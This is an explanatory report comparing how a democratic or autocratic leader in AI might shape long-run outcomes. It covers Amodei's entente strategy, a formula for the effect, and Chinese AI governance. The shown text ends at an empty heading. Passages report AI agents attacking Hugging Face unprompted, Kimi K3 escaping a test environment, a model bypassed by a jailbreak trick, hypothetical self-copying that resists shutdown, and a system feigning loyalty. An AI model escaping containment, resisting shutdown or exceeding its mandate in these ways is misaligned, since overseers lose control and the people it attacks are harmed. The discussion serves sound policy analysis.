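# Does the political system of a leading AI power determine long-run outcomes?

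## What the question asks and how it can be broken into parts

Companies in the United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence, and a state with a long enough lead might gain more power over its rivals than any earlier technology has given. The United States is a democracy and China is an autocracy. Researchers in AI governance disagree about how much that difference would matter over centuries. Some think a world shaped by a democracy would be far better than one shaped by an autocracy. Others doubt that any state will get to shape the world, or that a democracy with so much power would remain democratic. Others expect the main danger to come from AI systems that no government controls.

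Part of the disagreement comes from people answering slightly different questions with the same words, so it helps to settle the words first.

### The terms

A political system is the rules that decide who governs a state, how they can be removed, and what limits their power. The American system includes a presidential election every four years and courts that can strike down a president's orders. In the Chinese system, a single party picks the country's leaders from among its own members.

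A democracy is a state whose voters can remove its rulers in competitive elections and whose courts, legislature and free press limit those rulers between elections. Denmark is a clear example. An autocracy is a state whose people cannot remove its rulers in competitive elections. China and Russia are both autocracies, although Russia holds elections. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the yearly survey of the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg, rates Denmark among the world's three most democratic countries and classes China as a "closed" autocracy and Russia as an "electoral" one.

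The leading AI power is the state whose government or companies first have the most capable AI systems, and which can direct how those systems are used. If an American company built the best system but the US government could not command or stop the company, the United States would not be the leading AI power, and the company's own governance might matter more than the US constitution.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. The same system could keep a firm's accounts, design a chip and draft a treaty. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses the phrase "powerful AI" for much the same thing and notes that several American developers openly aim to build it. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Even the best human chip designer would have little to add to its chip designs.

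The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term decisive strategic advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Mateusz, in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes him as defining it as a lead large enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives two examples: new weapons of mass destruction and a cyberattack that disables all of a rival's means of retaliation. *Demonstrating Restraint* uses a stricter definition, under which the holder must be able to get its way across every lever of power and keep that position indefinitely. But a state could gain such a position without being able to keep it. Bostrom's narrower definition is more useful here because it leaves open how long the advantage lasts.

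A state is dominant if it holds a decisive strategic advantage and uses it. A state can hold such an advantage without using it. Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it did not try to rule the world with them. It is debatable whether the early bomb gave the United States a decisive strategic advantage, but the country did not become dominant in this sense.

Loss of control is the outcome in which AI systems pursue their own aims and no human group can stop them. Suppose a government puts an AI system in charge of its cyber-defences, and the system copies itself onto computers abroad, resists every attempt to shut it down and keeps acquiring more machines. From then on, it makes little difference to the outcome which government deployed the system.

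Lock-in means that a political system or a set of values becomes fixed for centuries or longer. If a ruler's army and police consisted entirely of AI systems loyal to him and his chosen heirs, he would never have to fear that soldiers might refuse an order, so his regime could outlast any that has depended on human soldiers.

### Three futures

The question compares what happens after one state pulls ahead, and there are three broad possibilities.

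One state may lead and dominate the others. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes this as a shift from anarchy, which in international relations means a world with no authority above the states, to hierarchy. The leader's political system would have its greatest influence in this future, because everyone could end up living under the leader's own rules or rules it chooses for them.

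Rival powers may instead agree on limits. For instance, the United States and China might cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model and let inspectors check compliance. Each would keep its own political system. The leader's system would then matter mostly because it affects which promises the leader can make and keep.

Alternatively, the rivals may stay in a lasting stalemate, with two or more AI powers and none able to dominate the others. The powers need not be equal. Mateusz describes a United States that could win a war against China and its partners but would suffer sizable losses, or that bargains from a better position than before but still has to compromise. He also describes a more even stalemate, with proxy wars and displays of force like those of the Cold War, which he thinks could end in a war more destructive than any before it.

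Loss of control does not belong on this list as a fourth arrangement between states. It could cut short any of the three.

### Who leads, and what the comparison is between

In late 2026, American AI companies lead Chinese ones, by about seven months on average according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests of AI models into one index. By that index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* names Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, as the strongest public model and places the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, below the models of OpenAI, Google and Meta. Other tests show a smaller gap. The Bloomberg Intelligence analyst in The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) finds the gap at a record low but scores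 Anthropic's best model above the best Chinese one.

"The United States or China?" and "democracy or autocracy?" are different questions, but they are easy to treat as one while those two countries are in front. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* starts from a passage in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, does something like this. He writes of the lead that US companies have over "authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party", which compares one country's companies with a class of political systems and a particular party. That is a fair description of who is competing in 2026, but a guide to the next several centuries needs to separate at least four things that can vary independently: the country, its culture, the people who currently lead it, and its political system.

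Taiwan shows that societies with similar cultures can have very different political systems. It shares much of its cultural heritage with mainland China, yet it is far more liberal and pluralist, and its voters choose their president and have repeatedly voted the governing party out. So if someone worries about a Chinese lead because the Communist Party tolerates no opposition, their worry is about the party's system of rule, and "Chinese values" are a poor explanation of it. Taiwan's own history is stronger evidence, because the island was under martial law until 1987 and held its first direct presidential election in 1996, with much the same people and culture before and after the change. But Taiwan is only one small case. It relies on American protection and has never had the means to dominate anybody, so we cannot infer from it how a democratic China of 1.4 billion people would behave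 as a superpower.

Leaders also vary within a political system. Mao Zedong collectivised China's farms and Deng Xiaoping opened its markets, both under one-party rule. A country's political system can change too. Nord and colleagues moved the United States from "liberal" to "electoral" democracy for 2025, and Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy* (2026) finds that two other ratings also declined that year.

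One way to test whether an argument about AI leadership depends on the country or its political system is to suppose that China were democratic and the United States autocratic. Someone who wants America to lead because more researchers there work on keeping AI under control could still want that after the swap, at least for a while, because the argument is about a country at a certain date. But someone who wants America to lead because its voters can dismiss a bad government would have to favor China instead.

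### A formula for the direct effect

Mateusz divides a related argument, the case for an American race to superintelligence, into four claims that its supporters tend to treat as one. The first is that some AI system could give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage. The second is that it would be good for the United States to be the one that gets it. The third is that the United States could get it soon enough to make racing worthwhile. The fourth is that racing would remain its best option even after rivals react. A reader can accept any one of these claims and reject the next. The second is the one that involves political systems, and it can be split further.

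For the leader's political system to make a lasting difference by way of dominance, several things all have to happen. Five letters will do for them:

- k is the chance that humans keep control of AI.
- d is the chance that a lead becomes dominance.
- s is the chance that a leading democracy stays one.
- l is the chance that the result lasts.
- g is the gap in value between a lasting democratic order and a lasting autocratic one.

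Now compare two worlds that differ only in who leads. In one an autocracy leads, humans keep control, the leader comes to dominate and the result lasts. If an autocracy stays an autocracy, that world ends with a lasting autocratic order, whose value we can call A. In the other world a democracy leads and everything else goes the same way. That world ends with a lasting democratic order, worth D, if the democracy survives, and with A if it does not, which gives an expected value of sD + (1 − s)A. Subtract A, and what remains is s(D − A), or s × g. The difference appears only if humans keep control, the lead becomes dominance and the result lasts, so those three chances multiply it:

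direct effect = k × d × s × l × g

If k = 0.7, d = 0.3, s = 0.6 and l = 0.5, their product is 0.063. The direct effect is then 0.063g, or about 6 per cent of the gap between the two lasting orders. The formula is this report's own, and the numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured any of these chances.

Because the terms are multiplied together, changing any one of them changes the answer in proportion. Somebody who puts d at 0.9 and accepts the other numbers gets 0.189g. A sceptic might put d at 0.05, perhaps because, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues, very advanced AI may give no decisive advantage over rivals who are only slightly behind. That gives about 0.01g, an eighteenth as much, though the two may agree entirely about the merits of democracy. Even a small multiplier can matter, because 6 per cent of g is enormous if g covers the welfare of everyone who will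 live over the next thousand years.

The calculation assumes that a leading autocracy stays an autocracy. If it instead has some chance a of becoming a democracy before the order it creates is fixed, as Taiwan did on a small scale, then s − a replaces s. With a = 0.1, the direct effect falls from 0.063g to 0.0525g.

### The indirect effect

A leader's political system might also change k, the chance that humans keep control of AI. Scrutiny by the press and the courts may help a government catch a dangerous AI project in time, but a government that can order every laboratory to stop may halt them sooner. If either system raises k by 0.05, choosing it adds 0.05C, where C is the difference in value between a future in which humans keep control and one in which they lose it.

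If C equals g, the indirect effect is 0.05g, close to the direct effect of 0.063g. Many people would put C higher than g, since a lasting autocracy still has people in it and loss of control might leave none. The indirect effect is larger once C exceeds about 1.26g.

The effect through k, however, could favour either system. The direct effect favours the democracy for anyone who thinks g is positive, but the autocracy might be the system that raises k. The two effects would then work in opposite directions, and on these numbers an autocratic lead would be better overall when C is above 1.26 times g. Someone could therefore prefer democracy in every respect and still find that the answer depends on a five-point difference in the chance of keeping control, which is much smaller than anyone can estimate with confidence.

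### Where the formula is weak

Multiplying the four chances treats them as independent, but they are very probably linked. Mateusz warns that a race encourages both sides to cut corners on safety, so the conditions that make d high may make k low. He also warns that AI this powerful could concentrate power in a small ruling group and erode the democracy that the race was supposed to protect. If so, s is lower in the worlds where the leader dominates. If dominance cuts s from 0.6 to 0.3, the direct effect halves, to a little over 0.03g. The multiplication is sound if d is the chance of dominance given that humans keep control, s is the chance that democracy survives given both of those, and l is the chance that the result lasts given all three. But then no one can take an estimate of s directly from the history of ordinary democracies, because no democracy has ever dominated the world.

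The other weakness is that the formula allows for only two kinds of political system. Nord and colleagues use four, and count 31 liberal democracies, 56 electoral democracies, 57 electoral autocracies and 35 closed autocracies. They add that 21 countries are so close to the line between democracy and autocracy that measurement error could put them on the wrong side, so the true number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. The formula uses the same g for the difference between Denmark and North Korea as for the difference between a shaky electoral democracy and a mild electoral autocracy. And a leading power that lost its working checks and balances but still held fair elections would count as a surviving democracy, with no reduction in s, although much of what made its lead preferable might be gone.

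## The case for a democratic lead

Most people who want a democracy to lead in AI think that a lead could become dominance, that the result could last a very long time, and that a lasting autocratic order would be much worse than a lasting democratic one. In the formula, they give d, l and g high values. They also think a democracy with that much power has a fair chance of remaining a democracy.

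Dario Amodei has worked this view into a detailed plan, which he has changed several times since 2024.

### The entente strategy

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), starts from a fairly gloomy premise. He expects AI to improve health and reduce poverty, but he sees no strong reason to expect it to favour democracy or peace, because it will also make propaganda and surveillance more effective. He concludes that democracies must be ahead when powerful AI arrives. His best guess at how to manage this is an "entente strategy", which has four steps:

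1. A coalition of democracies secures the supply chain for AI. Its members protect their own access to advanced chips and to the machines that make them, and they block or delay their adversaries' access.
2. The coalition scales up quickly and gains a clear lead, even if only for a while, and turns it into military superiority. Amodei calls this the stick.
3. It offers a share of AI's benefits to any country that supports its efforts to promote democracy. This is the carrot, and he compares it to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology.
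4. As more countries accept, the remaining adversaries become isolated, until they do better by giving up the competition and taking the same offer than by facing a stronger opponent.

He hopes that, if all of this works, the result will be an "eternal 1991", named after the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left democracies without an equal rival.

Amodei thinks a democratic lead in AI could also help democracy inside other countries. Autocrats survive partly by keeping people from finding out how many others share their discontent. A coalition with better AI could get information past the censors and give every dissident an adviser as skilled as Srđa Popović, who helped to topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. He describes this as a long fight that the dissidents might lose.

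The US government has tried something like the supply-chain part. In December 2025 it announced Pax Silica, a coalition on AI supply chains with eleven signatories, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*. But the think tank CEPA points out that Canada and the European Union were missing. The US government also decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China for a 25 per cent fee while demanding that its partners coordinate their export controls. Allies have little reason to give up sales to China if the United States keeps making them.

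### How Amodei changed the plan

By January 2026 Amodei had become more worried about what democracies might do to their own citizens. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he ranks the groups that might use AI to seize or abuse power. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first and democracies with advanced AI second, ahead of other undemocratic countries with large data centres and ahead of AI companies, including his own. Soldiers and police officers sometimes refuse orders, but AI systems might not, so even an elected government could get around its safeguards with very few people's help. Amodei would still arm democracies with AI, in "all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home and wants close oversight of autonomous weapons.

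He thinks being ahead matters a great deal because each generation of AI can help build the next, so the leader might keep pulling further ahead. He is also unsure that nuclear weapons would still protect the states that fell behind, since powerful AI might find ways to locate submarines or blind the satellites that detect a launch.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposes making the coalition more like a formal alliance. Members would share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries, adopt compatible safety rules, defend one another and reject AI-powered repression at home, while keeping full authority over their own affairs. Joining would be easier than under the 2024 version, which required countries to support the coalition's promotion of democracy. A country that is not a natural ally could join by meeting the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole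 world would. But he now considers the stakes higher, writing that a state with powerful AI facing one three years behind could be like Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen.

In September, Amodei called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to. He wants outside evaluators to work inside every leading developer, companies in democracies to agree on limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments to seek agreements with autocracies as far as they can verify compliance. But he still wants the United States to stay ahead. To that end, he backs limits on chip exports, better protection against theft, and action against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model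 on the outputs of another developer's model (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

It is hard to slow down and stay ahead at the same time. Amodei would like an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, but the American lead is only about seven months by Epoch AI's measure. If American companies delayed a dangerous capability by twelve months and Chinese companies kept to their old schedule, the Chinese companies would reach it five months before the American ones. The United States could delay that long and stay ahead only if China slowed down too, either because it agreed to or because it couldn't get the chips and the American models it learns from. A lack of access could slow China. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Amodei's company, attributes much of the Chinese laboratories' progress to distillation and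 to chips obtained through smuggling or loopholes. If that is right, slower American progress would leave them less to copy.

Anthropic competes with these laboratories and stands to gain from restrictions on them. Other AI companies have similar interests. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives the example of Alexandr Wang, who, as head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the "AI War". The companies' conclusion could still be right, but their interests are a reason to check their factual claims about China carefully.

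### Aschenbrenner's version

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, reached a similar position in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays that puts more weight on military power and government control. He thought AGI by 2027 was plausible, and that automated AI researchers might then make a decade of progress in a year or less. A lead of a year or two could therefore matter as much as a lead of decades in ordinary weapons. His example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with far better technology defeated a large Iraqi army in about 100 hours of ground fighting.

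Aschenbrenner also sees a lead as a safety margin. A country that is two years ahead can pause for six months when its newest system behaves strangely and still stay ahead, but a country that is two months ahead would lose its lead. Anthropic makes much the same point about close races. This argument doesn't depend on the leader's political system, since an autocracy that was two years ahead could pause for just as long. It favours the United States mainly because the United States is already ahead and could more easily build a long lead.

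Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take charge of developing superintelligence through a national project, and he wanted much tighter security at AI laboratories before then. He would also offer other countries, including autocracies, a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to attack them if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

He says he wants free societies to lead because he does not know which values are right, not because he is confident in American ones. In his view, a ruler with superintelligence could crush everyone who disagreed and permanently impose his own plan.

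### Removing bad rulers

Part of the case for democracy is that it makes mistakes easier to undo. Suppose a government adopts a harmful policy at the start of a four-year term, and voters have an even chance of removing it at each election. The policy will last eight years on average. A ruler whom nobody can vote out may keep it until he dies. Autocracies do change course, but Deng Xiaoping could open China's markets only after Mao died in 1976.

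AI could make this difference larger. Coups, general strikes and soldiers refusing to shoot have sometimes ended an autocrat's disastrous policies, but a ruler with automated forces would have much less to fear from them. A democracy with automated forces would lose those checks too, but if it had kept its elections, it could still remove a bad government. Amodei sees public alarm about AI, and the pressure it puts on politicians to regulate, as democratic accountability working as it should.

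Elections only help with mistakes that can still be corrected afterwards. If a government loses control of its AI systems, voters can't fix that four years later. Elections also do little for people who can't vote in them. About 4 per cent of the world's people live in the United States, so if it came to dominate the world, nearly everyone affected by its mistakes would have no vote in its elections. Letting coalition members govern themselves, as Amodei proposes, would help their citizens but do nothing for countries outside the coalition.

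### Moral progress

The moral-progress argument is about what people might come to value over a very long time. One supporter of an American lead made it in an October 2025 post, where he asked whether his preference was just selfish. He isn't American, but he has many American friends and has spent more time in the US than in China.

He judges futures mostly by how well people's lives go and puts no separate value on democracy or human rights, so he concedes that average welfare under Communist Party rule might be fairly high. He thinks China's persecution of Tibetans and Uyghurs is deeply tragic, but that it would barely affect total welfare across trillions of future people, most of whom would be culturally Han Chinese if the Party controlled the future. He thinks censorship might ease, because rulers who knew that nobody could overthrow them would have less to fear from dissent. If small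 drones could stop a violent rebel, for example, there might be less need to police what everyone else said. He also thinks superintelligence might let central planners process information as well as markets do, or at least avoid another Great Leap Forward.

He isn't sure of all this, noting that authoritarian regimes have rarely loosened their grip even when secure, and that free speech may be worth little if it can't change anything. But he claims that the Party's future would be stuck at "pretty good" while the best futures are enormously better, so his argument doesn't require the Party's future to be miserable.

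He argues that the best futures probably depend on moral ideas that almost nobody holds yet. Over the last few centuries people have extended their concern to peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals, and he thinks most of these changes began in the West. If the far future contains huge numbers of animals or conscious computer programs, it will matter a great deal whether the dominant society can be persuaded to care about them. A society where people can argue for strange ideas and win others over seems more likely to come to care. He expects any moral truth to look unlike current ideologies, and he thinks open argument would lead to results most people would prefer even if there is no moral truth. He attributes the difference between societies more to their system of government than to their culture, and cites Taiwan as evidence.

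On this argument, g could be large even if life under a lasting autocracy were good. If a lasting autocratic order would achieve 10 per cent of the best possible value and a lasting democratic one 30 per cent, then g is 20 per cent of the best possible value. But these figures rest on the assumption that a comfortable and peaceful world for everyone falls far short of the best. Someone who thinks such a world already has most of the possible value would put g much lower.

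Democracies might also fail to adopt the better ideas. He admits that the United States has terrible factory farms and that only a small minority in the West hold the moral views he likes best. One reader replied that the views he should like least, such as the belief that some people deserve eternal punishment, are also more common in the West. Researchers who had run a survey on that question disagreed. They found consistent support for eternal extreme punishment among about 16 to 19 per cent of Chinese respondents, against 10 to 14 per cent of Americans. But the gap is small, the survey was online, and the researchers had to discard well over half of the original sample for careless or inconsistent answers, so the result is weak evidence about which society would make more moral progress.

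The post also discusses nearer-term dangers. It argues that loss of control is more likely under a Chinese lead, because fewer people in China understand the risk and because China would probably be only just ahead, with both countries racing hard. It grants that the Chinese state might run a single central project and so avoid a race among its own companies, but argues that this would help only a little. It reaches no firm view on war, since a large American lead might convince China that fighting was hopeless or might make it desperate. Overall, the post still favours an American lead, and it says it would be good for many more people in China to work on AI safety and moral philosophy.

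### Exposing dangerous projects

Whether humans keep control of AI (k in the formula) may depend on how quickly outsiders find out that a project has gone wrong. In a democracy, a journalist can publish a leak, a court can demand documents, and an employee can resign and say why. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and explained his reasons. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, credits his resignation with helping to bring worries about AI safety into the mainstream. A researcher at a Chinese laboratory who did the same would take a much greater personal risk.

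Anthropic reports that in 2025 only three of thirteen top Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results, and none had published tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also cites an American government body's finding that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. This gap may have causes other than the political system. Chinese developers had less computing power and were trying to catch up, and American developers in the same position might also have skimped on testing.

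The argument also fits badly with Aschenbrenner's plan. The secrecy that helps protect his national project from spies would also keep out reporters and make whistleblowing a crime. The United States built the atomic bomb in secret during the Second World War, and most of Congress knew nothing about it. The more an AI project resembles that one, the less a free press in the country running it affects k.

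### What the winner does next

Gwern, who writes about AI and statistics, asks in *'Winning' AI Arms Races* what the United States would do if it reached AGI a year or two before China. China would see that AGI was possible, learn or steal some of the method and start a crash programme. The United States could use its lead to sabotage Chinese laboratories by hacking, or bomb them with the approval of the United Nations. It could share the technology and hope that this bought China off. Or it could enjoy a year of very fast growth and then face a rival with AGI. Gwern doubts that a real government would carry out any of the drastic options, and says that people who favour a race should say which one they have in mind.

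A former member of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team argues that the United States would need more than better AI systems than China's. If a Chinese system could disrupt American control of nuclear weapons even occasionally, the danger would be intolerable, even if an American system could do the same to China far more reliably. The United States would therefore need to stop China from ever reaching certain capabilities, and to know that China had stopped. Researchers have done little work on how to check that a country isn't building AGI.

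In reply, Anthropic describes a continuing contest with no finish line, in which democracies use their lead to set rules and get better terms. It thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months might be achievable, and that talks with China about safety would go best from that position. Amodei argues that a lead could keep growing, because better AI helps to build better AI. In the entente strategy, China eventually finds that it gains more by accepting the coalition's offer than by competing.

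If leads grow by themselves, China never catches up and Gwern's question mostly goes away, but the case then depends on the claim that a lead becomes dominance. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he shows it, and asks how a marginal advantage in models would outweigh factories, energy and alliances. If leads don't grow, the coalition needs China to accept the offer. China would have to believe that the coalition would keep sharing the benefits after China, its only serious rival, had disarmed, and the coalition would have to be able to verify that China was complying. A temporary lead is therefore worth having mainly for the deal it could secure, and the entente strategy is much more detailed on how to get a lead than on how to make the deal last. The physicist Max Tegmark goes further in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, arguing that the strategy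 is against America's own security interests.

### Who the coalition leaves out

Amodei often compares AI to nuclear weapons, but in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, written for the Toda Peace Institute, Jordan Ryan (2026) thinks he has missed half of the history. The nuclear age produced alliances, but it also produced the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which included rivals. A germ designed with the help of AI would not stop at the coalition's borders. Ryan argues that to manage such risks, inspectors must be able to look wherever the danger is, and the countries that must obey the rules need some part in writing them. Poor countries with weak hospitals and cyber-defences are among the most exposed, yet in Amodei's June essay they appear only as recipients of whatever the coalition decides to share.

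Ryan wants the United Nations General Assembly to start work on verification now, and wants a body broader than any one coalition to have the power to restrict the most dangerous systems. He concedes that biology and software are hard to inspect. Negotiators spent a decade on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention before the United States rejected their draft in 2001. He sees this difficulty as a reason to start early.

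Amodei's defenders can point out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty was also unequal. It let five states keep their nuclear weapons while everyone else promised not to acquire any, an arrangement similar to a coalition that stays ahead and offers benefits to those who stop competing. They can also point to the September essay, in which Amodei proposes coordination with autocracies. But the nuclear bargain held partly because the main rival, the Soviet Union, helped to design it and kept its own weapons, whereas Amodei wants the main rival to give up the competition. The Soviet Union was one of the five nuclear states and a founding member of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which grew out of the same Atoms for Peace programme that Amodei uses as his model for offering benefits.

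The first reactions from China were hostile. Alberto quotes the Communist Party-controlled *Global Times* describing the September proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and protect an American monopoly. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a policy adviser's letter in The Straits Times, argues that Amodei's language makes this worse, since he asks for China's cooperation while calling the country a "grave danger". Gentler wording might help a little, but any Chinese government that read the essays would still see that it was being asked to accept second place.

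## The case that an autocratic lead would be no worse

People who doubt that a Chinese lead would be worse than an American one seldom defend one-party rule. Some think the Communist Party would be better than the US government at keeping AI under control, which would make k higher under a Chinese lead. Others think American power looks less attractive to foreigners, and to poorer Americans, than its supporters assume, which would reduce g.

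### A question from a non-citizen

In April 2025, a post on the forum LessWrong, *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, questioned an assumption that Amodei and Aschenbrenner share. The writer is a citizen of neither country and thinks the outlook for AI is grim whoever builds it. But if a government could make AGI serve its national interest, the writer asked, how would a foreigner fare under an AGI loyal to the American Constitution compared with one loyal to "Marxism with Chinese characteristics"? The writer saw no obvious reason to favor either side, and thought China's governing class was much more intelligent than America's.

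Several replies argued that American democracy would protect even foreigners, who have no vote in it. American courts, newspapers and voters might stop somebody from using an early AGI to seize power, which would help everyone. Censorship in China could hide reckless decisions and early accidents from the rest of the world. One reader said that intelligence in a government is good news only if that government cares about you.

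Another point in the replies was that almost nobody gets to choose between American AGI and Chinese AGI. A more realistic choice is whether China reaches AGI 6 to 12 months after the United States or 3 to 6 months after. So even someone who is sure that an American lead is better still has to show that a few extra months outweigh the downsides of a race.

### Why a party that fears rivals might restrain AI

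An essay from June 2026 makes a fuller case. Its writer had assumed that a repressive government must not win, but began to doubt this after hearing Victor Shih, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego, in Patel's 2025 podcast interview *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*.

Shih thinks the party puts keeping power above good policy, and would accept slower growth or even deaths before it gave up control of the banks or let scientists become more independent. In his view, it therefore fears that someone, abroad or in its own ranks, will use AI against it, or that AGI will "take off" and undermine its authority, so it will want a way to stop everything. He cites a Davos speech by Ding Xuexiang, then the senior official responsible for AI, who said in Shih's paraphrase that China can't go all out on AI without knowing what the brakes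 are. Shih expects the party to put people with the power to stop an AI system into every agency and company that uses one.

If he is right, the same motives that make the party hard to trust also make it more likely to stop an AI system that might become a rival. The US government mostly leaves development to private companies, and the June essay predicts that it will step in late, perhaps only after a leak or a public outcry.

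Some of this is better supported than the rest. Ding gave his speech in public, and Shih has studied the Chinese elite for years. Shih says that every major Chinese internet company has a team that can shut things down. He infers that DeepSeek has one too and is "all but certain" of it, though he has not seen it. It is conjecture that such a team would recognise a dangerous AI system. When Patel asked what would make the team shut a system down, Shih's example was an AI producing material about Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, faster than the censors could remove it. A team watching for banned material might not notice a model copying itself onto other computers.

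The desire to keep power could also make the party rely on AI more. A ruler who worries about disloyal officials and soldiers has a strong reason to replace them with machines that obey. One reader of the June essay suggested that the party might find AI better than people at enforcing loyalty, and the writer agreed it was a good point. The party would then restrain AI systems that looked disloyal and give a great deal of power to those that looked loyal, even though the most dangerous system might be one that only appeared loyal.

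### Is China already holding back?

The June essay offers three signs that China cares about other things more than winning. China has turned down Nvidia's H200 chips, though the US government now allows their sale. Chinese courts have limited employers' freedom to dismiss workers whom AI has replaced, and the government has publicised the rulings. Investment in Chinese AI is also much lower, with private investors putting in $12.4 billion in 2025, compared with $285.9 billion for American AI. Even if we add $56 billion, the highest estimate of Chinese government funding the writer could find, the Chinese total is less than a quarter of American private investment alone.

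These facts have other explanations. A government that wanted a strong domestic chip industry in ten years would refuse the H200 whether or not it feared AI, and the essay accepts that this may be the reason. The court rulings reduce what a company can save by buying AI, so they probably slow its adoption by businesses, but a laboratory can train a dangerous model before it has many customers. The government has also been promoting AI. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the government as encouraging the spread of AI at home and treating it as a source of growth. Shih himself says that Xi Jinping wants to beat the United States and that the government will spend heavily and help DeepSeek get chips.

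Events since June have weakened the contrast further. When the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI joined Amodei's September call for a slowdown, the state newspaper *China Daily* dismissed it as a "coordinated play", according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Washington also rejected the idea. Thorbecke reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks that worry Americans, and said that Chinese developers might need to speed up to feel them. Some of China's apparent restraint may simply result from being behind.

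### Can the party stop a dangerous system?

The party can stop a product. In April 2026 regulators issued rules, effective 15 July, for chatbots that imitate people. According to AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI, any platform that hosts such chatbots and has more than 100,000 monthly users must send a security assessment to its local internet regulator. Before the rules took effect, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent all shut down the feature that let users create their own chatbot characters. Three of the largest American technology companies seem unlikely to withdraw a feature so quickly because of a federal rule. But regulators can see a public chatbot much more easily than they can see what is happening inside a training run.

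A larger problem for Shih's argument is that many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. DeepSeek, for example, cannot shut down copies that people have already downloaded. According to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, roughly 70 per cent of derivative models on Hugging Face build on Chinese ones. The Chinese government seems to be growing more cautious about open release. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, think it is moving towards a system in which developers could freely release basic models, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive ones would stay in China.

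Open weights do have one safety advantage, which is that outsiders can download and test the models without Beijing's permission. In August 2026 Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the barriers of a UK AI Security Institute test environment, according to researchers cited in The Tribune's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke attributes a similar finding about Kimi K3 to the US-based Frontier Security.

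### Officials who hide bad news

A person who can stop an AI system is useful only if somebody reports the danger. The June essay raises the concern that officials inside Chinese companies would behave as Soviet officials did before the Chernobyl disaster, ignoring a fault or fixing it superficially because nobody wants to cause trouble.

On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned fellow doctors about the illness later named COVID-19, and the police made him sign a statement saying he had spread false information. On 23 January 2020 the authorities sealed off the city of 11 million people. The state could act on an enormous scale, but it did so 24 days after his warning. A virus can spread a long way in that time, and an AI system copying itself over the internet could spread further.

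Patel asked why China kept its Zero-COVID restrictions for so long, and Shih answered that the party's instinct to protect its power repeatedly leads to poor policy. Shih also said that decisions have moved into small groups that Xi chairs, where almost everyone else ranks below him and nobody would dare to argue. He thinks Xi works hard at policy and is probably better prepared than current American leaders. But if Xi wrongly decided that an AI project was safe, it is hard to see who would tell him.

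A worried engineer in China could still warn the party privately, which the June essay calls speaking "up" rather than "out". This could work well if the right official received the warning, understood it and wanted to act. An American engineer can try that too, and can go to a newspaper if it fails, as Jacob Coxon's public resignation from Anthropic showed. Foreigners would also learn less about a Chinese accident. Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, believes that China takes AI risk seriously. But she thinks its conduct over COVID-19, the one precedent for her forecast, suggests it would shut outsiders out after a major incident and not share what had happened. In the 2025 discussion, another reader called the two countries equally opaque because top laboratories publish little in either. But the world did learn that OpenAI's agents had attacked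 Hugging Face, and outsiders would find it much harder to discover a similar attack inside a Chinese company.

### How much safety work China does

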